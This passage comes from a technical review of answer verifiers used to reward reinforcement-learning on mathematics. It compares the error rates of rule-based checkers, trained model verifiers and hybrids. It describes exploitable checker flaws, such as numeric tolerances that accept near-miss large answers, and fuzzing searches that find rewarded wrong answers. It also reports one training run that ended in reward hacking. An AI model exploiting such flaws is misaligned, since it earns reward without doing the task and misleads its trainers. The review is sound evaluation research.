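These shares depend heavily on the mix of rewrites, because half of all the pairs test whitespace or punctuation. The rejection rates within each group give a different picture of the LaTeX setting:

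| Group of rewrites | Pairs | Rejected | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% | 93.0% |
| Sets | 634 | 37.5% | 3.8% |
| Delimiters | 1,067 | 18.7% | about 3% |

The LaTeX setting is as likely to fail on a rewritten set as on a stray full stop or line break. Whitespace accounts for most of the failures because the test contains 25 times as many whitespace pairs as set pairs. Xin's conclusion may still be right in practice, since sets are rare in the collected answers, but that depends on how often models put stray characters inside the text that the checker extracts. When a response ends with a boxed answer and a full stop, the full stop is normally outside the box, where it does not affect the check.

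How the test passed answers to the library could also matter. Hugging Face warns that the parser will extract nothing from LaTeX unless it is inside a mathematical environment, such as dollar signs or a box. The same documentation lists spaces and dots among the details that normalisation fixes. Xin does not say whether the answers were in such an environment, or whether the full stop came before or after its closing mark, so some of these rejections may not occur in a normal training set-up.

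These errors are simple to fix where they occur. The mathematics checker in AReaL, a reinforcement learning system from Ant Group (2025), deletes line breaks and trailing full stops before comparing answers.

### Answers that get no verdict

Xin ran every comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit and counted crashes, timeouts and parsing errors separately from rejections. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a verdict:

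coverage = (acceptances + rejections) / all inputs

The other three configurations returned a verdict on every pair, but the symbolic cascade returned one on only 27,299 of 31,266 (87.3%). It accepted all of those, so its false negative rate is zero over the pairs with a verdict and 12.7% over all pairs. The 3,967 pairs without a verdict include all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets.

The cascade and the string normaliser fail on almost the same answers, although Xin attributes their failures to separate causes. The cascade leaves some pairs without a verdict, while the normaliser judges every pair and errs by rejecting. The normaliser rejected about 4,080 of the 31,266 pairs. On the pairs that both programs judged, they disagreed only 0.4% of the time, or on about 110 pairs. The normaliser's other rejections, about 3,970, must therefore be pairs on which the cascade gave no verdict,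 and they make up practically all of the pairs the cascade left unjudged.

Engineers can use the distinction to see what to repair, but it doesn't affect a policy trained with Ant Group's AReaL checker, which gives a reward of 0 both when the comparison raises an error and when it times out. NVIDIA advises recording whether extraction succeeded alongside the reward, so that such failures at least appear in the logs.

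### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The clearest false positive in the audit comes from the cascade's numeric step, which uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001. It accepts an answer that differs from the reference by no more than one ten-thousandth of its size, so the allowed difference is 0.1 for a reference answer of 1,000, 1 for 10,000, and 100 for a million. The step therefore rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.

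Xin tested this by adding 1 to numeric reference answers. The cascade returned a verdict on 1,287 of the altered answers. It rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected every altered answer.

The aggregate false positive rate is 16.0% (206 of 1,287), with a 95% confidence interval from 14.1% to 18.1%. This rate is the share of large numbers in the sample, so the narrow interval doesn't show how often the checker would be wrong on other problem sets. The rate would be 0% on a competition whose answers are all below 1,000 and 100% on counting problems with six-digit answers. The error is systematic in the sense used earlier because it depends on the size of the answer. A policy that estimated large answers to within a hundredth of a percent would earn the same reward as one that calculated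 them exactly.

The cascade is only a reference implementation, but the same flaw exists in training software. The AReaL checker also tries a string match, a numeric comparison and a symbolic comparison in turn, with the same relative tolerance. According to a comment in the code, the tolerance has a significant effect on results for GSM-Hard, a dataset of word problems with large numbers. The code also contains a stricter rule for whole numbers, but the programmers disabled it. By default, the checker also accepts numbers that are 100 times too large or too small, apparently so that a percentage can match a fraction. If the reference answer is 50, both 0.5 and 5,000 pass.

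A smaller tolerance only raises the answer size at which the checker starts to miss an added 1. With the tolerance of one part in a million used in NVIDIA's example code, this happens at about a million. The guide recommends choosing the tolerance for each task and testing the checker on near misses that it must reject. For whole-number answers, an exact comparison removes the problem.

### Why these are not error rates on model output

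Each rewrite counts once in Xin's totals, however rarely a model would produce it. The effect is easy to calculate for Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. It rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation pairs and about 2.83% of the rest, which gives 20.1% overall because the two parts are about equal in size. If only 1% of the pairs had tested whitespace, the same checker would have rejected

0.01 × 37.2% + 0.99 × 2.83% ≈ 3.2%

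Even this does not describe real responses, many of which state the answer exactly as the reference does.

Xin nevertheless calls the audit's result a lower bound on the false negative rate for real model outputs, reported as about 38%. That figure is a share of rejections, not a false negative rate. Even if it were a false negative rate, the audit would not give a lower bound on it, because the audit overrepresents difficult forms and its rejection rate in the plain-expression setting, 46.2%, is already higher. Xin also compares the four acceptance rates with a Hugging Face figure of about 94%, but that figure comes from checking reference answers against themselves, which is easier than checking them against rewrites.

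A program that accepted every answer would score 100%, so a high acceptance rate alone does not make a verifier good. The paper reports false positives only for wrong answers made by adding 1 to the correct one, so it does not show whether the more accepting configurations also accept other kinds of wrong answers.

The generated answers also affect the ranking. Without them, acceptance is 57.5% for the plain-expression setting, 84.1% for the LaTeX setting, 87.8% for the string normaliser and 88.3% for the cascade. The normaliser drops by more than seven points and falls from first place to second, although Xin says that the order is unchanged.

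Xin, an independent researcher working alone, trained no models, so the audit does not show how much any of these errors would slow or distort training. The code and individual verdicts are public, so a team that knows how often its own policy writes answers in each form could reweight the results to get an estimate for its own training run.

### Fuzzing verifiers with generated responses

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for a wider range of false positives by fuzzing, a software testing method that generates many awkward inputs to expose faults. Ray wrote two versions of each verifier, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules, and ran both on the same generated responses.

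The three workloads were simple arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, here written in the JSON data format. The wrong responses included a correct number followed by a contradictory final answer, a function that prints the expected result instead of returning it, and a tool call with the wrong argument. Ray repeated the test with ten random seeds and averaged the results:

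| Workload | Correct responses per run | Incorrect responses per run | False positive rate, buggy version | False positive rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80 | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 0 | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 0 | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

The high rates show that the planted bugs work, but they don't measure how common such bugs are. The effects of the repairs are more useful. The buggy arithmetic checker took the first number anywhere in the response and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numeric tolerance eliminated the remaining 28.

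Ray also measured how easily a search could find the bugs without seeing the code. The search tried responses from a fixed pool and found a wrong answer that earned the reward within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four attempts in all 100. A simple learning algorithm, which adjusts one number per response template, reached an average reward of 0.97 on the buggy arithmetic checker, but the strict version accepted only 17% of its responses. These experiments used no language model, so they show that the bugs are easy to exploit when the exploits are already among the available responses, but not how soon a policy would discover them.

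Ray then ran some of the generated cases through existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct arithmetic responses and 10 of the 60 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 16.7%. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. Ray treats these acceptances as a mismatch with the experiment's stricter rule. Accepting such responses is an error only if the task requires a marked answer, so the 16.7% is not comparable with a rate of accepting wrong numbers.

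A second checker, built on SymPy, accepted the same 40 correct responses and none of the 60 incorrect ones. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, which must all have been incorrect because it accepted every correct one, so it evaluated only 36 incorrect responses. The third program, jsonschema, which checks whether JSON data has the required structure, accepted none of 80 incorrect tool calls because it could not parse any of them. Its false positive rate of zero therefore does not show whether it would reject an incorrect tool call that it could parse.

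The strict verifiers' zeros are more meaningful because they show that the new rules block the cases that fooled the buggy versions. Ray limits this claim to the generated cases, not all possible responses. If the 120 wrong arithmetic answers were a random sample of a policy's mistakes, zero acceptances would still be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. But the answers come from templates aimed at known bugs, which the strict rules also target, so a result of zero is close to guaranteed. Running ten seeds adds little because each draws from the same pool.

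The tool-call and Python workloads contain no correct responses either, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have zero false positives. Rejecting wrong answers, however many, therefore can't prove that a verifier has no faults, although accepting even one proves that it has a fault.

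## Rule-based checkers and language models judged on the same answers

Xin's correct answers came from rewriting rules, and Ray's wrong ones came from templates. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) instead tested verifiers on both right and wrong answers that reasoning models gave while solving problems, then trained a policy with several of the same verifiers. A later revision of the paper is titled *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

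The test set has 8,000 labelled responses to problems from four collections: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math (training problems from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project) and Skywork-OR1 (training problems from the Skywork Open Reasoner). OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing the extracted answer with the reference answer, given the question, and deciding whether the two were equivalent. It was instructed not to solve the problem itself, so a correct answer counts as wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

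People also labelled 1,000 of the examples and agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.93, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. At that level, the two differ on roughly 2% to 4% of examples, depending on the share of correct answers. That is good for an annotator, but the error rates being measured are about as small. If a checker appears to reject 5% of correct answers, a noticeable part of that could be GPT-4o's mistakes.

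### Three checkers on four problem sets

The table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on responses from the larger of the two models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The first checker comes from verl, a reinforcement learning library, and mostly compares strings. The other two, the checker from Qwen's mathematics project and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, parse LaTeX.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
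|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The string matcher in verl rejects about 14% of correct answers, and the two parsers reject 7% or 8%. All three have their lowest recall on Skywork-OR1, where the string matcher scores 0.78 and the Hugging Face checker 0.88. Huang and colleagues built their hybrid verifiers on the Hugging Face checker, so using the 0.78 figure would overstate how many correct answers those hybrids had to recover.

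Precision was about 0.99 or higher throughout, which partly reflects how often the model was right. The lowest value, 0.988 for the Hugging Face checker on Skywork-OR1, means about 11 wrong acceptances for every 1,000 correct responses. If half of all responses were correct, the false positive rate was about 1.1%.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar limits. To choose a checker for Skywork-OR1, the developers read a small sample of verdicts by hand, dropped two candidates, and compared how many rollouts the remaining checkers accepted. They warn that Math-Verify can still fail on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. They also found that parsing can alter the reference answer, in which case the checker compares the response with the altered version.

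The rule-based checkers did much worse outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions, which means the checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Science answers presumably contain more words, units and descriptions than mathematical ones, and a program for comparing formulas cannot interpret these.

### Why recall falls as models improve

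Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers have a higher false negative rate on responses from stronger models, meaning they reject a larger fraction of the correct answers. The share of rejected answers that are correct also rises.

A likely reason is that stronger models solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to check. Suppose a checker rejects 2% of correct answers when the answer is a plain number and 20% when it is a complicated expression. If a weak model solves 800 problems of the first kind and 50 of the second, the checker's false negative rate is about 3%. If a strong model solves 950 and 600, the rate is about 9%. The checker is equally accurate on each kind of problem for both models, but more of the strong model's correct answers are complicated expressions. Varied data has the same effect because it includes more kinds of answers that the checker's programmers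 did not anticipate.

One of the rejected answers is to a trigonometry problem that gives the sines of two angles and asks for the acute angle β. The reference answer is π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. A programmer could add a rule that converts degrees to radians, but it might conflict with other rules. Xu and colleagues found a correct answer of 18.8 rejected because the reference was 18.8°. The obvious fix for that case is to delete the degree sign, but in the trigonometry problem that would leave 45 to compare with π/4. Choosing the right fix requires information from the question, which isn't available to a checker that receives only the two answer strings.

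In another case, the problem is to count the points inside a convex n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross, given that no three diagonals pass through the same point. The reference answer is C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, which means the number of ways to choose four of the n corners. The model gave the same number as a formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A parser that doesn't support the C notation will probably treat the superscript as a power.

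### Small language models on the rejected answers

A language model can make these conversions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used as a verifier, multiplied 45 by π/180 and accepted the answer. Huang and colleagues tested how often such models succeed by giving them only the answers from the 32-billion-parameter model that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. They limited the verifiers to seven billion parameters because larger ones would be too slow for training.

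The next table gives average precision and recall for four of them. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and are not published measurements. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a fine-tuned version of the first model, and general-verifier is a model other researchers trained to compare answers.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | False positive rate if 20% of the rejected answers are correct | The same if 40% are correct |
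|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5.8% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.4% | 6.4% |

Precision and recall do not determine the false positive rate by themselves. Let π be the share of the rejected answers that are correct. Per rejected answer, the verifier accepts π × recall correct ones, and its precision fixes how many wrong ones it accepts alongside them. Dividing by the share of wrong answers, 1 − π, gives

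FPR = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × π/(1 − π)

A verifier that guesses at random accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its precision equals π, the share of answers that are correct. If a results table includes a random-guess row, a reader can therefore take π from it and calculate a verifier's false positive rate from its precision and recall. The two values of π above are assumptions, though the second is close to the 38.5% in Xu and colleagues' audit. The calculated rates are rough in any case, because each precision and recall is an average over four problem sets with different shares of correct answers.

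The comparison also slightly favours the trained verifiers, because they saw the question as well as the two answers. Huang and colleagues gave the untrained models only the answers, to stop them from overthinking, but some equivalences cannot be judged without the question.

### Human verdicts on 168 disagreements

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared Math-Verify with a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3, and had people judge answers on which the two disagreed. The problems require equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions as answers. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the responses. The researchers took 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two annotators judged each answer, and the researchers dropped the cases where the two annotators disagreed,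 leaving 168.

The annotators sided with o3 in 158 of 168 cases (94.05%). This is not o3's overall accuracy, because nobody checked the answers where the two verifiers agreed. Removing cases where the annotators disagreed also made the remaining ones easier than average.

The published counts imply that Math-Verify accepted at least 83 wrong answers among the 168 on which it and o3 disagreed. Of these answers, 93 were not equivalent to the reference, and o3 can have accepted at most ten of those because it was wrong only ten times. A reader could easily overlook the false positives, since the three failures that Aggarwal and colleagues print are all wrongful rejections. The sample does not show how common false positives are, because the researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement. But the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured on ordinary mathematics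 may not hold for matrices and piecewise functions.

In one failure that Aggarwal and colleagues print, the reference answer is −4ni, with the imaginary unit in upright type, and the response is −4in. They attribute the failure to both the changed order and the different i. The upright i is the more likely cause, because the computer algebra library behind Math-Verify normally ignores the order of factors in a product.

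Strong models also make mistakes, often by accepting wrong answers. Tao and colleagues found that o3 was the most permissive of the verifiers they compared, and it gave credit for a set that was only partly correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting answers, and cite one with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. Their counterexample is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

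### The error rates of a hybrid verifier

In a hybrid verifier, a correct response loses its reward only if the program and the model both reject it. A wrong response earns the reward if either accepts it. If the model's error rates come from the responses that the program rejected, the combined rates are

FNR(hybrid) = FNR(rules) × FNR(model)

FPR(hybrid) = FPR(rules) + (1 − FPR(rules)) × FPR(model)

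The combined false negative rate is the product of the separate false negative rates. The combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of the separate false positive rates when the program rarely accepts a wrong answer, because the factor in brackets is then close to 1.

On DeepScaleR, the Hugging Face checker has a recall of 0.935, so it misses 6.5% of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has an average recall of 0.49 on the answers that the rules reject, so it should recover about half of those misses. Adding half of 0.065 to 0.935 gives about 0.968, which matches the recall Huang and colleagues measured for the hybrid of the two.

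The hybrid misses 2.6% of correct DeepScaleR answers. The program alone misses 6.5%, and these answers are also harder for the 7B DeepSeek model, which misses about 40% of them but only 7.3% of all correct answers. If the two made mistakes independently, the hybrid would miss only about 0.5% (0.065 × 0.073).

The order of the two verifiers also matters. Alone, the 1.5B DeepSeek model has a recall of 0.774 on DeepScaleR, well below that of the rule-based verifier, because small reasoning models can overthink simple cases. If the rule-based verifier runs first and accepts those cases, the model can't wrongly reject them and has fewer answers to check.

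The cost in false positives can be worked out from the same results. For every 1,000 correct responses, a verifier accepts 1,000 × recall × (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Subtracting the figure for the rules alone gives the number that the model adds:

| Model added to the Hugging Face checker | DeepScaleR: correct recovered | DeepScaleR: wrong added | Skywork-OR1: correct recovered | Skywork-OR1: wrong added |
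|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33 | 9 | 26 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39 | 11 | 42 | 12 |
| general-verifier | 52 | 1 | 99 | 9 |

On Skywork-OR1, the smallest model adds more wrong acceptances than right ones. Huang and colleagues write that the hybrids keep precision above 98%, but in their own Skywork-OR1 results, eight of the ten hybrids fall below that level, and the one with the smallest model reaches only 95.4%. Some of the 33 wrong acceptances could be correct answers that GPT-4o mislabelled. The DeepSeek models also sample their verdicts at random, so differences of a few answers per thousand mean little. On DeepScaleR, for example, the smallest one has slightly more wrong acceptances alone than as part of the hybrid, which would be impossible if its verdicts were fixed.

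J rises only if the share of correct responses that the model recovers exceeds the share of wrong responses that it newly accepts. If three quarters of the DeepScaleR responses were correct, the model newly accepted nine of about 333 wrong responses (2.7%) and recovered 3.3% of the correct ones, so J would rise only from 0.921 to 0.927. On Skywork-OR1, the smallest model would lower J if more than about 44% of the responses were correct. The general-verifier hybrid does much better on both sets.

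### Training with a second opinion

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, starting from the base model. In the DeepScaleR runs, the policy received its reward either from the Hugging Face checker alone or from that checker combined with the 1.5B DeepSeek model. The revised paper gives these results, including runs on other problems:

| Training problems | Test | Rules alone | Hybrid |
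|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | average of mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | average of mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| General science | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 |

The hybrid gained 2.3 points on DeepScaleR but took 25.7% more time, compared with 6% for TinyV, because the DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The rule-based run might also have improved with that much extra time, but Huang and colleagues argue that it had little left to gain, since its score was close to that of Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier model trained on a tenth as many problems. That comparison is indirect, because the earlier model's problems were also easier.

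They also looked for reward hacking in these runs. At each saved checkpoint, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and used GPT-4o to compute an oracle reward. The oracle reward stayed close to the training reward for the rules alone, the hybrid with the untrained DeepSeek model, and the hybrid with general-verifier. Only the run with the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B ended in reward hacking. Reward hacking therefore does not explain the other hybrids' higher scores, unless GPT-4o made the same errors as their verifiers.

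The scoring of the benchmarks is a bigger difficulty. The first version of the paper reports every DeepScaleR result twice, with a rule-based checker and with GPT-4o as the grader:

| Benchmark | Rules alone, graded by rules | Hybrid, graded by rules | Rules alone, graded by GPT-4o | Hybrid, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| MATH500 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
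| Minerva Math | 37.5 | 41.2 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.2 | 42.5 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| Average | 55.1 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 60.4 |

The hybrid's lead is 3.2 points under one grader and 2.0 under the other. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the order reverses. GPT-4o accepted answers that the rule-based grader had rejected, worth nearly 16 points for the rule-trained policy but only about nine for the hybrid-trained one. If training on a rule-based checker taught the policy to write answers in the form the checker accepts, one would expect the rule-trained policy to gain less from the switch to GPT-4o, not more.

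With GPT-4o as the grader, the whole lead comes from two competitions, AIME and AMC. Their answers are mostly plain numbers, so format disputes are unlikely to explain the lead. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and AMC 2023 only 40, and the AMC gain is three questions. Huang and colleagues averaged AIME scores over 32 sampled attempts from the start. They later did the same for AMC, and the lead under rule-based grading then shrank from 3.2 points to 2.3.

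Each configuration appears to have a single training run, which is understandable because one run takes 32 graphics processors about three days. The first version also reports the best result from each run. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints raises every score, especially in runs that fluctuate more. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of a two-point lead is due to the verifier. Cai and colleagues did repeat their runs on DeepScaleR, and their results with a different second verifier, TinyV, were mostly negative. It is therefore still unclear whether adding a second verifier helps on this dataset.

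The theory gives little reason to expect a large gain there. Huang and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and without that penalty random errors should only slow learning. If the lead is real, it may come from correcting systematic errors. When the rules reject every correct answer to a problem, the hybrid can make a useless group of rollouts useful, even though the average J hardly changes.

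The verifier that did better in the static test did not produce a better policy either. The run with general-verifier averaged 57.8 when graded by rules and 60.0 when graded by GPT-4o, both slightly below the run with the untrained 1.5B model. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that static accuracy does not predict training results. A simpler explanation is that the two models have nearly the same recall once they are combined with rules. Their recalls are 0.86 and 0.49 on the answers that the rules reject, but 0.987 and 0.968 as hybrids on DeepScaleR. The effect of a two-point difference in recall could easily be lost in the noise of single runs.

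*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a related mismatch for programming problems. When Qwen3 8B was trained with model-based verifiers, a verifier with four billion parameters had high recall but lower precision than one with 30 billion, and it provided poor training rewards. This comparison also had one run per verifier, and the paper cautions that it does not isolate the effect of precision.

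General science should show a larger benefit, because the rules miss around half of the correct answers there. The hybrid gained 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, or about seven questions. If the policy answered each question only once, the standard error of the difference is about five points, larger than the gain itself. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gain, since comparing answer letters is easy.

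Aggarwal and colleagues likewise found that a strong model-based verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, worked best for training on problems with complex mathematical answers. Their result supports using a strong verifier on answers that rules cannot parse. However, GPT-OSS-120B had also produced the reference answers for those problems, by majority vote over eight attempts, so the same mistake could affect both the reference answer and the verdict.

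## Small models trained to recognise equivalent answers

General-verifier comes from General-Reasoner, a project on reasoning across many subjects, and writes out its comparison before giving a verdict. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it recovered 86% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, far more than untrained models of similar size, but the policy trained with it was no better. Several other groups have built small models for the same job, hoping to match the accuracy of a large judge with little enough compute for use in training. They have measured accuracy in detail but training gains much less often.

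### How xVerify learned to compare answers

xVerify reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and outputs only a verdict. TinyV, by contrast, sees just the final answer, so a program has to extract it first. xVerify does the extraction itself, which helps when a response changes its answer near the end or never puts it in a box.

To train xVerify, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 evaluation sets. The questions cover mathematics, multiple choice, short answers and classification, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. GPT-4o judged each selected response twice, with different prompts. People checked every label in the two test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics and the cases where GPT-4o's two verdicts differed, so many of the training labels come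 from GPT-4o alone.

Chen and colleagues then added variants to all three sets. GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer. The researchers also used over 1,000 patterns to reword the sentence that announces the answer, for example from "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". They fine-tuned 14 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the resulting 43,204 training examples. The number in each model's name gives its size.

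The labels also reflect some conventions. When a response named one multiple-choice option but wrote out the content of another, the annotators judged it by the content. They marked a response wrong if it was irrelevant to the question but happened to contain the right answer. A checker that reads only the option letter will disagree with some of these labels even when it works as intended.

### False negatives behind the F1 scores

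On the main test set, xVerify-0.5B-I gives the right verdict on 96.9% of responses and Math-Verify on 65.9%. Most of this 31-point difference comes from questions that Math-Verify was not built for, such as classification questions, where it accepted none of the correct answers. On mathematics alone, the scores are 94.6% and 86.7%, a difference of about eight points.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but not the two error rates. The rates follow approximately from the published figures. Accuracy gives the number of wrong verdicts, E. F1 then gives the number of correct responses that the verifier accepted, TP:

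TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

Math-Verify rejected between 267 and 295 of the correct mathematics responses, or 27% to 29%. It made 310 errors on the 2,331 responses and had an F1 of 82.55%, which means it accepted 733 correct ones. Other verifiers' results put the total number of correct responses between 1,000 and 1,028. The total is at least 1,000 because xVerify-32B-I accepted that many correct responses. It is at most 1,028 because an older checker from DeepSeek accepted 662 correct responses and made 366 errors, so it could have rejected at most 366 more.

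The table gives the ranges calculated this way for mathematics. The second test set uses sources that were not in xVerify's training data. Its mathematics problems all come from LiveMathBench, a benchmark in English and Chinese.

| Verifier | False negative rate, familiar sources | False positive rate, familiar sources | False negative rate, LiveMathBench | False positive rate, LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
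| Math-Verify | 27–29% | 1–3% | 45–49% | 2–4% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 6–9% | 3–5% | 20–25% | 3–5% |
| xVerify-7B-I | 2–5% | 3–5% | 7–14% | 3–5% |
| GPT-4o | 1–4% | 4–6% | 5–11% | 4–5% |

xVerify improves on Math-Verify by missing fewer correct answers. It accepts wrong answers about as often, or slightly more often. On familiar sources, J is about 0.70 for Math-Verify and 0.93 for xVerify-7B-I.

The smallest xVerify model does much worse on the unfamiliar problems, where it rejects at least a fifth of the correct answers. In mathematics, the F1 of xVerify-0.5B-I drops from 93.7% to 80.0% on the second test set. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy and F1 fall by less than 1.5 points on that set, but they are describing scores over all question types. Part of the drop in mathematics occurs because only about a fifth of the LiveMathBench responses are correct, which lowers F1 at fixed error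 rates, but this does not explain the rise in the false negative rate.

Math-Verify's rates here are also much higher than the 7% that Huang and colleagues measured. Half of the prompts that produced these responses set no answer format, and the added variants deliberately include unusual expressions. In a training run that asks for a boxed answer, Math-Verify would fail less often, leaving fewer answers for xVerify to recover.

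### Accuracy on an independent benchmark

A fairer comparison requires test data that the verifier's own developers did not choose. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, provide 2,000 responses to 1,000 questions from 41 sources, with labels from at least two people each. Every question has one correct and one incorrect response, so a program that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The balance also makes accuracy easy to convert:

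accuracy = ½ (1 − FNR) + ½ (1 − FPR) = (1 + J) / 2

A score of 92% therefore means a J of 0.84, but it does not show how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives.

A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five large language models split three to two. Only 291 are correct, so a program that rejects everything scores 70.9%.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All | Hard set |
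|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 79.6 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 93.8 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 92.0 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
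| Rejecting everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The smallest xVerify model scores 14 points lower here than on its developers' test set. It is also less accurate than Math-Verify on numbers and slightly less accurate on expressions, the two answer types that matter most in mathematical training. The larger ones do better.

CompassVerifier, a later family of trained verifiers, does about as well as xVerify on the main set and somewhat better on the hard one. But Qwen3-4B, a general model given only a prompt, also reaches 92.0% on the main set, so special training has no clear advantage over a general model this good on ordinary cases. Training may still help at smaller sizes, since the general model Qwen3-1.7B scores 81.1%, lower than xVerify-0.5B-I, which has less than a third as many parameters.

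The specialised verifiers score well above Qwen3-4B on the hard set, but the way Yan and colleagues chose the responses exaggerates the lead. On every item, at least two of the five models used to select the responses were wrong, so the five could not average above 60% unless they changed their verdicts when tested again. Their published scores average 60.6%. Two of the five belong to the same Qwen3 family as Qwen3-4B and may share its mistakes. This selection also explains part of the difference Gupta and Joshi report between general models, which lose about 20 points on hard items, and the best systems, which lose only eight.

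Comparing the two sets is misleading for Math-Verify too. Its accuracy rises from 67.0% to 76.0% on the supposedly harder set because most of the answers there are wrong and Math-Verify rejects most answers. The text of the VerifyBench paper gives 72.4% as the highest accuracy on the hard set, but its results table lists accuracies as high as 87.9%.

### Equations, unordered lists and unusable verdicts

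Expressions and free text are the hardest answer types for most of these models. In Yan and colleagues' more detailed breakdown for several general models, GPT-4o judged 96.9% of integers correctly but only 87.1% of answers with several values and 78.1% of equations. Models often rejected the right values for being in a different order from the reference, even when the order did not matter. They also rejected unsimplified formulas that looked unlike the reference, without checking whether the two were equal. Long expressions give more opportunities for this mistake because a correct answer can differ from the reference in many places.

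Trained verifiers make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate benchmark by Li and colleagues, also called VerifyBench, in which specialised verifiers were more accurate than general models but rejected some correct answers written in a different form. This matches xVerify's higher false negative rate on LiveMathBench. Training on rewritten answers teaches a small model many equivalent forms, but recognising an unfamiliar one may still require calculation.

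False positives are common on disputed answers. Yan and colleagues say their hard set contains a large share of wrong answers because larger models tend to accept them. Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern from the CompassVerifier paper, where most samples that verifiers disagreed on were incorrect.

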